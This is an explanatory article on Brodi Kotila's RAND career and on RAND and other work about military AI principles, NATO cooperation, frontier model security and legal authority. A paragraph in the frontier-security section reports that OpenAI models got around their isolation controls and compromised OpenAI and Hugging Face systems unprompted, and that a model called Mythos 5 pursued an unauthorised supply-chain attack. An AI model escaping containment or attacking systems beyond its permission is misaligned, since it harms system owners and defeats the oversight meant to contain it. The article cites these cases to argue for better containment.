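# Brodi Kotila's RAND work on military AI, AI security and technology law

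## Kotila's career and her AI reports at RAND

Brodi Kotila is an American lawyer and political scientist at RAND, a nonprofit in Santa Monica, California, that does public policy research, much of it for the US government. Between 2011 and 2017 she held government posts, first on legal and personnel questions in the military and later on homeland security. Her last post was Assistant Secretary for Strategy, Plans, Analysis and Risk at the Department of Homeland Security, which handles border security, disaster response and infrastructure protection.

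AI policy proposals often give government departments tasks such as writing a regulation or training the people who will use a system. Kotila has spent much of her career in offices that receive such tasks, which is the main reason to take an interest in her views on AI. It is uncertain how much she has worked on the subject. None of the RAND publications on AI in the table below lists her as an author, but the table is incomplete and she may have written on AI elsewhere.

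### Training and government posts

The fullest account of Kotila's career is *Dr. Brodi Kotila*, a speaker's biography from IDGA, which organises defence and government conferences. She has a BA and a PhD in political science, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Harvard respectively, and a JD, the standard American law degree, from Yale. She also served as an intelligence officer in the Navy Reserve.

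From 2011 to 2014 she was special counsel to the Defense Department's general counsel, its chief lawyer. She advised the general counsel and the Secretary of Defense on efforts against sexual assault in the forces, the role of women in military service, and carrying out the repeal of "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", the policy that had barred openly gay people from serving. Congress voted for the repeal in December 2010, but it took effect only in September 2011, after the President, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had certified that the forces were ready.

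Her next posts involved more management than law. She led work across several departments for the White House Domestic Policy Council on issues affecting veterans and military families, including mental health care, suicide prevention and employment. She then became chief of staff to the Under Secretary of the Army, the Army's second-ranking civilian, and advised on recruiting, training, health care and the restructuring of headquarters. At Homeland Security, according to IDGA, she led department-wide policy development and planning and managed the Office of Policy, which had 180 employees and a budget of about $40 million.

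According to an undated IDGA biography, Kotila's work at RAND supports the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense on strategic planning, legal and regulatory analysis, risk mitigation, emergency management, and military personnel and health. The list does not mention AI, although legal analysis and risk mitigation could include it, and the biography may predate some of her work.

These posts are good evidence that she knows how a department turns a policy into orders, budgets and training, but they are not evidence of technical knowledge of AI. Her experience would help a lot in working out which official has to approve a new rule for military software, and much less in judging whether a given defence would stop a skilled thief from copying a model.

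### RAND's AI publications and their authors

Several of RAND's publications on AI deal with matters that concern Kotila's former departments. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020) examines the Pentagon's readiness. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) covers the risks and opportunities of military use, while *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (Black, 2025) covers only the ethical side. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026) discusses cooperation between the United States and the European Union, whose membership partly overlaps with NATO's.

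*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, covers the security of advanced models. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), covers the law. Jackson (2026) argued for resilience and risk management as part of national AI strategy in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. The table also includes RAND's *Preparing the Homeland for Great-Power Conflict* (2026), which is about an emergency-planning exercise called WEST ROOK rather than AI, but is close to Kotila's work at Homeland Security.

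| Work | Subject | Named authors | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarraf | Defense Department's readiness for AI | Tarraf and a team | Commissioned study |
| Black and colleagues | Military use of AI | Eleven | Research report |
| Black | Ethics of military AI | One | Expert Insights |
| Giambertoni | US–EU cooperation on AI | One | Research report |
| Mitch and colleagues | Security of frontier models | Seven | Research report |
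| Romanosky and colleagues | Law and catastrophic harm from AI | Three | Research report |
| Jackson | National AI strategy | One | Expert Insights |
| RAND | Homeland emergency exercise | None | Corporate publication |

The publication types differ in weight. A research report presents findings and goes through peer review. Expert Insights are shorter pieces giving a specialist's perspective on a current policy question; Black's takes up three pages in a Royal Air Force publication. Corporate publications include brochures and newsletters. WEST ROOK is in this last group and has no named author, so readers can't tell from the publication who designed the exercise or drew lessons from it. Kotila's relevant background is not evidence that she did.

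### How RAND's studies come about

RAND funds its research partly through commissions from sponsors and partly through philanthropy. It does much of its sponsored government work in federally funded research and development centres. Each centre is a research body that an outside organisation runs for a department over a long period, which gives the department ready access to expert advice without employing the experts itself.

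In the study of the Pentagon's readiness for AI, the client set the question but the researchers had a good deal of freedom in how to answer it. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's short summary of the study, explains that Congress asked for an assessment in the defence authorisation act for 2019, as did the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Joint Center then sponsored the research. Tarraf's team worked within RAND's National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded centre sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The team reduced the wording of the statute to three objectives, gathered views widely, and did its own review of the department's AI investments. It also drew on historical case studies and the existing literature.

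According to a summary on *rand corp*, FedScoop's news page on RAND's government work, the study found the Joint Center ambitious but short of the vision, strategy and resources it needed to spread AI across the department. This is some evidence that RAND can criticise the office that pays for a study, though it is weaker than it looks because few offices object to hearing that they need more resources. A study that told its sponsor to give up a programme or a power would be a better test.

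Homeland Security has a similar arrangement. RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024) traces the centre's legal basis to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which allows the department's secretary to set up such research centres. FedScoop put the department's contract with RAND at $494 million over five years, or about $99 million a year. Kotila's clients at RAND thus include two departments that used to employ her. Having worked at a department probably helps a researcher give advice it can use. It may also make the researcher less likely to ask some questions, such as whether the department should have the job at all.

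Donors also fund work on advanced AI at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which starts much of its research on its own initiative. No government client sets the questions for this research, although donors' interests can still influence which ones receive attention. The centre's work includes studying the security of frontier systems, the computing power AI requires, and the overlap of AI with biotechnology, as well as drafting and critiquing specific legal options. It draws on researchers from throughout RAND, so someone in Kotila's position could contribute to a project without belonging to the centre.

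RAND attaches the same assurances to its research reports regardless of who funds them. For example, in the publication notice for *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (2024), a study for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, RAND promises rigorous peer review and says its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. Such review should catch errors of method and claims that go beyond the evidence. It is less suited to correcting a research question that was too narrow, because the client and the researchers agree on what to study before reviewers see a draft.

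### Joint reports and personal views

Most of RAND's larger reports have several authors, which limits what anyone can infer about one of them. An author line does not show who drafted a chapter, argued against a recommendation, or accepted a compromise to finish the project, and reviewers may also have changed the wording. If Kotila were listed with six others on a report about AI, it would be fair to say that she had put her name to the conclusions as a whole, but not that any particular conclusion was her idea.

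James Black shares responsibility for the 2024 report's findings with ten co-authors. Black wrote the later piece alone, so its comparison of AI to the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet is Black's own. Jackson goes further and writes in the first person.

Talks and testimony are also personal in this sense, and RAND counts congressional testimony and media interviews among its ways of informing the public. There is little record of Kotila's own. IDGA billed her as a speaker at one of its events, but the biography gives neither the topic nor the content of her talk, so the invitation is not evidence of her position on AI.

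### Terms

Definitions of AI in defence tend to be broad. *Code Command and Conflict* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, counts as AI any digital or physical system that can do things that normally require human intelligence, such as perceiving, learning or deciding, and can work in changing surroundings with varying autonomy. The British definition that Black cites is similar but puts more emphasis on machines that learn from data. *Military AI* is AI used by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. This breadth matters because a mistake in a system that orders spare parts has very different consequences from a mistake in one that selects targets. Spending is growing fast. The Belfer Center gives an estimate of $9.2 billion worldwide in 2023, double the previous year's figure, and a forecast of $38.8 billion by 2028.

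*Responsible-use principles* are published rules on how armed forces may build and use AI. The US Defense Department adopted its principles in 2020. According to *Responsible AI*, a page from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), it was the first military in the world to do so. The CDAO is now responsible for turning the principles into policy, tools and training. *Interoperability* is the ability of different countries' forces to operate together. It depends on procedures and people as well as equipment. Two allies that own the same system may still be unable to use it together if their rules for it conflict.

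A *frontier AI model* is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models that exist when it is developed. The label is relative, so a model can lose it without changing. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that encode what a model can do. They are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies them gets the model's core capabilities without paying to train it.

*Critical infrastructure* means systems such as power, water, transport and communications whose failure would endanger the public or the state. Because these systems depend on one another, RAND grouped them into seven classes to trace how an attack on any one class could disrupt the others.

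A *wargame* is a structured exercise in which participants make decisions in an invented crisis so that researchers can study their choices. It need not involve combat. The US military has used wargames since shortly after the Civil War, and RAND describes them as a way to gather information, help people learn and aid decisions. A game can reveal that two agencies both expect to use the same trucks, but because the designers chose the crisis, the game cannot give a reliable probability that it will happen.

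*Legal authority* is the power that a statute, regulation or order gives an agency to act or to require others to act. An agency with the staff and the will to inspect an AI company may still lack the authority to demand entry. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) looked for existing US government powers that could apply to advanced AI. It listed the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law among the most promising. Congress passed none of these statutes with frontier models in mind, and LawAI concluded that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

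## Military AI: ethical rules and cooperation within NATO

There is no confirmed report by Kotila on the ethics of military AI, or on NATO and AI. RAND's online list of work from its National Security Research Division includes studies of generative AI for influence activities and of export controls on AI. However, the list gives titles without authors, and other parts of RAND also publish on defence, so such a report could still exist.

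RAND researchers other than Kotila have worked on related questions. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Morgan and colleagues judged an international ban on military AI unlikely in the near term and recommended closer alignment with allies on policy. In *Effective Digital Capability Development* (2025), Lucas, Huismans and colleagues advised NATO to coordinate its digital transformation better and to use spiral development, which means releasing a system early and improving it in repeated cycles. Any proposal from Kotila would have to fit existing US and NATO rules.

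### The American and NATO principles

The US Defense Department's 2020 list has five ethical principles for AI, according to *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. NATO's list is very similar but has six. NATO published it with its first AI strategy in 2021. It reaffirmed the principles in a revised strategy in July 2024, according to the Defense Tech Insights blog post *No, NATO Did Not Quietly Publish an AI Doctrine Today* (2025).

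| NATO principle | US principle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | None | Development and use comply with national and international law |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsible | People exercise judgment and care, and remain answerable for the system |
| Explainability and traceability | Traceable | Staff understand the system and can audit its data and design |
| Reliability | Reliable | The system has defined uses, and testing covers them throughout its life |
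| Governability | Governable | Operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off |
| Bias mitigation | Equitable | Developers take steps to reduce unintended bias |

The American list omits lawfulness, but this matters little because the law of war binds US forces anyway. A bigger problem is that both lists are very general. Neither sets an acceptable error rate or names the official who must approve a system. CSET noted that the department had turned to putting its principles into operation, under the heading of "responsible AI", and wanted to use the same framework with allies. Defense Tech Insights distinguishes NATO's 2024 strategy, which offers guidance, from a doctrine that would turn it into operational practice.

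### Applying the principles to one system

A NATO member that has adopted the principles would still have much work to do to apply them if it bought, for example, a system that searches satellite images for missile launchers.

The buyer could make reliability part of the contract by specifying the kinds of image and terrain the system must handle and how many launchers it may miss or wrongly report. Testers would then need images that the supplier had not used in development. A system trained mostly on desert scenes might perform badly in snow, and a good average score could hide this. Bias here would often mean this kind of uneven error rate, though it could also mean that the system mistakes certain civilian vehicles for military ones.

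A commander would need those test results in a more usable form than "ninety-five per cent accurate". Launchers are rare, so even a system that wrongly flags few ordinary lorries could produce more false alarms than real detections. If there are 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, and the system finds all 10 but also flags 1% of the rest, it will report about 110 launchers, of which about 100 are something else. The commander would therefore want a second source of evidence before approving a strike. Traceability would mean keeping the image, the software version and the name of whoever approved each step, so that investigators could reconstruct the decision.

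Suppose the commander approves a strike on what turns out to be a grain lorry. The supplier may have concealed a weakness, the testers may have skipped winter conditions, or the commander may have ignored a warning. People remain responsible under both sets of principles, but neither set divides responsibility among the supplier, testers and commander. A department could do so by naming in advance who accepts the test results, who permits use in a given theatre, and who approves each strike. Otherwise, the blame is likely to fall on the commander, who acted last and may have had no way to discover the fault.

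Human approval is also less of a safeguard than it sounds, because an officer who has a few seconds and no information beyond the system's output can do little except agree. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability but does leave more room for human error and miscalculation. If so, the training and workload of the people who work with a system deserve as much testing as the software.

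GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes a study that NATO's Science and Technology Organization released in January 2026. The study, from a panel on human factors and medicine, considers how to balance human decision-making against increasing machine autonomy. Allies have no obligation to follow it.

### Differences between allies

The same launcher-finding system becomes harder to use when a second ally's aircraft would carry out the strike, because that ally has to decide whether to trust the first one's tests. NATO's 2021 reliability principle allows certification by the alliance or by individual members, so two countries can both follow it while testing to different standards.

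Secrecy makes this worse, because if the first ally cannot share the images it used for testing, the second cannot repeat the test. Even sharing the output may cause confusion. One country's software might label a vehicle "probable launcher" at 60% confidence and another's only at 90%, but a combined map would show the two labels as equivalent.

Differences in law and policy can also hinder cooperation between allies, even when the technology works perfectly. Most NATO members have joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, but the United States has not. An American planning tool that matched weapons to targets could therefore recommend attacks that would be illegal for many allies to carry out. Policy differences might be smaller but still cause delays, for instance if one ally required a second analyst to check every detection and its partner did not.

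Maj. Gen. Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, has warned of a similar problem in geospatial intelligence, the analysis of images and location data. Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI* reports that Lynch wants common policies and data standards before members' AI systems develop in incompatible ways. The argument about timing is a good one, because writing a shared data format into a contract costs much less than replacing a format after several forces have built their systems around it.

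However, common standards could be hard to keep current, because NATO works by consensus among 32 members and AI systems may change faster than the allies can agree. They also fit poorly with the repeated quick releases that Lucas and colleagues favour, because each release could make the previous test results out of date. Allies could probably agree more easily on how to record and share test results than on what result is good enough. Each government could then use the same information to decide for itself whether to rely on a partner's system.

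### US and NATO policy in 2026

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury. Central Command accessed Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform. Using a commercial model inside another company's platform adds at least two suppliers to those who might be held accountable for an error, and a change by either supplier could mean that earlier tests no longer apply.

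The American principles are the department's own policy, so its leaders can revise them without a vote in Congress. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* proposes that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 include safeguards for safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. A statute would be harder for a future secretary to abandon, but slower to correct if Congress wrote in a technical requirement that soon became obsolete. That is a reason to legislate on who must approve and report on a system and to leave test methods to the department.

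NATO has less power over its members than Congress has over the Pentagon. In November 2025, Defense Tech Insights described the July 2024 strategy as the alliance's most recent formal AI policy. The strategy's aims include responsible use, faster adoption and the protection of AI systems, which can conflict when a force wants a system before testing is complete. NATO can set conditions for systems it buys or runs itself, but for most of the alliance's forces, national defence ministries would have to write the principles into their own contracts, test procedures and orders.

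## Frontier model security, critical infrastructure and legal authority

Kotila's best-documented project at RAND is a wargame about attacks on American infrastructure. She has no confirmed part in RAND's studies of frontier AI security.

### The infrastructure wargame

Kotila developed and ran the game with Rich Girven and Anthony Vassalo, and the three received RAND's Leonard D. Schaeffer medal for it. The me.sh profile page *Brodi Kotila* reproduces the LinkedIn post, dated 5 July with no year, in which she announced the award. She described the medal as RAND's highest award for mission and impact.

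In the game, cyberattacks and other incidents hit critical infrastructure in the run-up to a possible war between the United States and a major adversary. Kotila explained that such attacks could slow the movement of American forces and weaken the country's will to fight. She wrote that the United States has never been in this position and may be unprepared to balance relief at home against military needs.

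Her team first researched the weak points of American infrastructure, the threats to it, and the authorities and resources agencies have for responding. It also studied how those agencies share information and coordinate. It then brought together senior policymakers from across the federal government to explore how they and others responsible for infrastructure would respond.

If an attack cut the power to a port city while the Army was loading ships there, hospitals, water plants and the port's cranes would all need emergency generators. Officials might have to choose between risking deaths in the city and delaying the ships by days. Legal authority is also split. A governor normally has to request federal disaster aid, and commands the state's National Guard unless the president calls it into federal service. A private company may own the power lines. By playing through such a crisis in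 a game, officials might discover before a war that nobody in the room can order the company to reconnect the port first.

Kotila said the team had presented its findings to the White House, the intelligence community, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the military services and several combatant commands. She did not describe the findings. She said these officials are using what they learned, but an announcement by someone who took part in the work is weak evidence of that. A revised emergency plan or a written agreement on who gets scarce equipment first would be stronger evidence.

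RAND may have published this game as *Inverted Rook: A New Wargame for a New Kind of Crisis*. The title fits, but RAND's *All Publications* page gives no other details. The same page lists WEST ROOK separately. Both WEST ROOK and the medal game involve scarce resources, but RAND says the players in WEST ROOK's 2025 edition were state and local officials in California working with federal partners, while Kotila described a game for senior federal policymakers. WEST ROOK could be a later version for a different level of government, but no published link confirms this, so it would be a mistake to treat the lessons of one as findings of the other.

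Kotila did not mention AI in describing the game.

### What a frontier developer has to protect

*Advancing U.S.–UK Cooperation to Secure Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 interim report with Oxford, is the closest match to Kotila's background in law and government among RAND's work on AI security. Her authorship of this report and of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* is unconfirmed.

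Early concern was mostly about model weights. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced a scale of security levels, the highest of which is Security Level 5 (SL5). In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe SL5 as protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, which have the resources of a state and expertise years ahead of anything public. Thiergart and colleagues want a standard written specifically for AI data centres that developers can update and that interferes as little as possible with their work.

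An audit could show only that a data centre "plausibly" meets SL5, because the skilled people an auditor hires to try to break in won't know techniques that a foreign intelligence service has kept secret. The audit would therefore have to rely partly on the design of the system, such as whether it has few routes in and is built on the assumption that some defences will fail.

The large size of model weights helps the defender. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and a data centre lets out no more than one gigabyte an hour, copying them over the network would take about six weeks, which would give the security team a fair chance of noticing. In practice the limit would be harder to set, because the data centre may also have to send answers to millions of customers.

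Limits of this kind do almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, the discoveries about how to build and train models that make them cheaper or more capable, because an engineer can simply remember an important one. RAND's report on these insights identified 44 ways an attacker might obtain them, in nine categories. It proposed five levels of security, each adding to the one before and matched to a more capable adversary. The central safeguard is compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the knowledge their work requires. At the lower levels this mostly extends ordinary company controls, while the higher levels involve increasingly isolated computer systems and buildings.

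Compartmentalisation could slow a company's research considerably. Researchers often make progress by hearing about a colleague's failed experiment, and a strict division of knowledge would prevent many such conversations. RAND leaves each organisation to decide which insights are worth protecting. This makes sense for the company's own interests, since it knows its research best, but a company has little reason to consider the harm to everyone else if an insight reaches a hostile government.

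A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of someone else's model and uses them to train its own. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had accused China-based AI companies of distilling American frontier models. CISA is part of Homeland Security, where Kotila was an assistant secretary. Even a perfect SL5 data centre would not stop distillation, because the copier uses the service that the developer sells. Checking customers' identities and watching for unusual patterns of use should help more, although a patient copier might look much like a large honest customer.

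Finally, the model itself may be a source of danger. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a test of the company's models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. In a separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software or services that others rely on. Both cases suggest that a developer's security plan should cover containing its models as thoroughly as keeping intruders out.

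### Who could require better security

OpenAI wants governments to require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they each control. Companies don't usually ask for rules that would bind them, but if OpenAI expects to adopt many of these measures anyway, a legal requirement would make its competitors pay for them too.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to serious risks, including how they protect unreleased weights, but it does not set a minimum level of protection. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's implementation of the act to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The Institute for Law & AI's conclusion that robust federal oversight would almost certainly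 need new legislation applies to security as well.

Mitch and colleagues set out four options in 2025. Congress could require developers of high-risk general-purpose models to meet security standards, and create an institute within the Commerce Department to inspect them and penalise or suspend those that failed. Alternatively, the Office of Management and Budget could use procurement policy to make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. An industry body could certify companies that volunteered, and withdraw the certificate from any that broke the rules. Or companies could regulate themselves, while the government helped with standards, intelligence about threats, vetting of staff and penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. The RAND team rated the options as follows:

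| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the team's judgments, based on interviews, existing literature and seven security regimes in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes worked less well when they lacked a capable lead organisation, clear requirements, a way to check compliance or a way to enforce it. That seems likely to hold for AI too. It is less certain that inspectors could keep up, because a frontier developer's systems change much faster than a chemical plant does. RAND's own income and donors, including the foundation Open Philanthropy, funded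 the study. RAND states that donors do not influence its findings.

Procurement looks like the quickest of the stronger options because it could begin without a new statute. But a developer could avoid the requirements by declining government work. A company that earned nearly all its money from consumers and businesses might do so if the requirements were expensive, and its model weights would be just as attractive to thieves.

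*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes beyond procurement and proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and set required safeguards for each level. The levels would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies. The nearest precedent in defence is the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories to watch the work.

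The comparison with nuclear facilities is useful, but it makes AI testing seem more advanced than it is. Inspectors can measure how much radioactive material a building holds, whereas testers have to find a model's dangerous abilities by experiment and may put the model in too low a category if they ask the wrong questions. Six months is enough time to publish a scale, but probably not to find out whether it classifies models correctly.

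The framework also covers liability. Legal protections designed for conventional military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risk. Removing these protections would give developers another reason to be careful. It would do less to prevent theft, because the victim of an attack might have to prove that it depended on a particular model stolen years earlier.

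Someone would have to write the technical requirements for any of these schemes. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* gives the job to federally funded research and development centres, which would agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. Taxpayers would then pay to find out which safeguards make ordinary research impossible. RAND runs several such centres, so it could end up writing rules that its own researchers had recommended, which is a reason to have another organisation review them.

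For now, the United States has voluntary commitments from September 2026, with a December deadline for outside auditors. In Mitch and colleagues' terms, these amount to self-regulation with a better way of checking compliance. The value of the audits will depend on what standard the auditors apply, how much they can see and whether they can publish unfavourable findings. Auditors can tell the government that a company's defences are poor, but the company can still refuse to fix them because the commitments are voluntary.

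### Cost, small firms and competitiveness

Mitch and colleagues accept that overly strict requirements could raise costs, keep small firms out of the market and hold back American companies competing with foreign ones, which are the usual arguments against heavier rules.

Fixed security costs weigh most heavily on small firms. If secure facilities and staff vetting cost $100 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.5% of its revenue on them, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 50%. A badly designed security rule could therefore also protect the largest developers from competition.

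Mitch and colleagues recommend the principle of proportionality, which deals with much of this by matching requirements to a firm's level of risk and its capacity to meet them. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model usually holds no frontier weights, so it would need only ordinary security. However, a high-risk firm can have little capacity. If a small firm found a cheap way to train a very capable model, its weights would be as dangerous if stolen as a large company's, and it would have far less money to guard them. Giving the firm access to a secure government facility, or paying part of its security costs, would make more sense than exempting it, which would leave an obvious target.

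The argument about competitiveness is harder to settle. Strict security slows research, and a foreign rival without such rules would not slow down. But a rival that steals a developer's weights gets the model without paying to train it. Good security can therefore preserve an American lead if it prevents the kind of copying that rivals do. If most of that copying is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs, a very expensive secure data centre would not stop it, and the money might be better spent on detecting suspicious customers.

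AI developers have strong reasons to guard their models, which are their most valuable property, but their own losses are only part of the harm a theft could cause. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer would lose some sales and reputation, while the patients would suffer most of the harm. A developer weighing only its own losses would spend too little on security. The difference between the developer's losses and the total harm is greatest for the few models that could help with very serious attacks, and a legal requirement limited to those models is easier to defend than one covering the whole industry. Mitch and colleagues similarly think strict, government-led standards may be warranted if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and lighter arrangements if the danger is more modest.

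### Cooperation with the United Kingdom

American rules would not settle what happens when an allied government tests, hosts or depends on an American model. The United States and the United Kingdom already have some basis for working together. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a memorandum under which the two governments' AI safety institutes would share information, exchange staff and work together on research, evaluations and guidance. The memorandum mainly concerns the safety of models, which is a different problem from protecting them against theft.

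Common security standards would be a natural next step. In October 2026 AISI set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need, and how it will work with industry to develop them. If American agencies wrote their own list, a developer with data centres in both countries could face two audits with different requirements. NATO has the same difficulty with its members' tests of military AI, but two governments should find it easier to agree than 32.

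Sharing intelligence about threats is cheaper, but its value depends on speed. A warning that hackers are using a particular method against one developer may help the others a lot that day but very little a month later. Intelligence agencies are often slow to release such warnings because doing so could expose a source. They could partly avoid this problem by sharing only the technical signs of an attack, without explaining how they learned of it.

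Joint exercises could test whether any of these arrangements would work under pressure. For example, officials might simulate the theft of an American company's model from a data centre in Britain. They would have to decide which country's police took charge and when to warn other developers, and consider whether the company could switch off a service that British hospitals relied on.

Some British researchers worry about that dependence. According to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), the school's researchers told MPs in July that the country could not count on continued access to the most advanced AI. A day later the House of Commons science committee published a similar warning, which included access from allies. An American company or government might refuse access for fear that Britain would let the model leak, and shared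 security standards would remove that good reason. They would not help if the US government wanted to keep the best models at home for commercial or military advantage.
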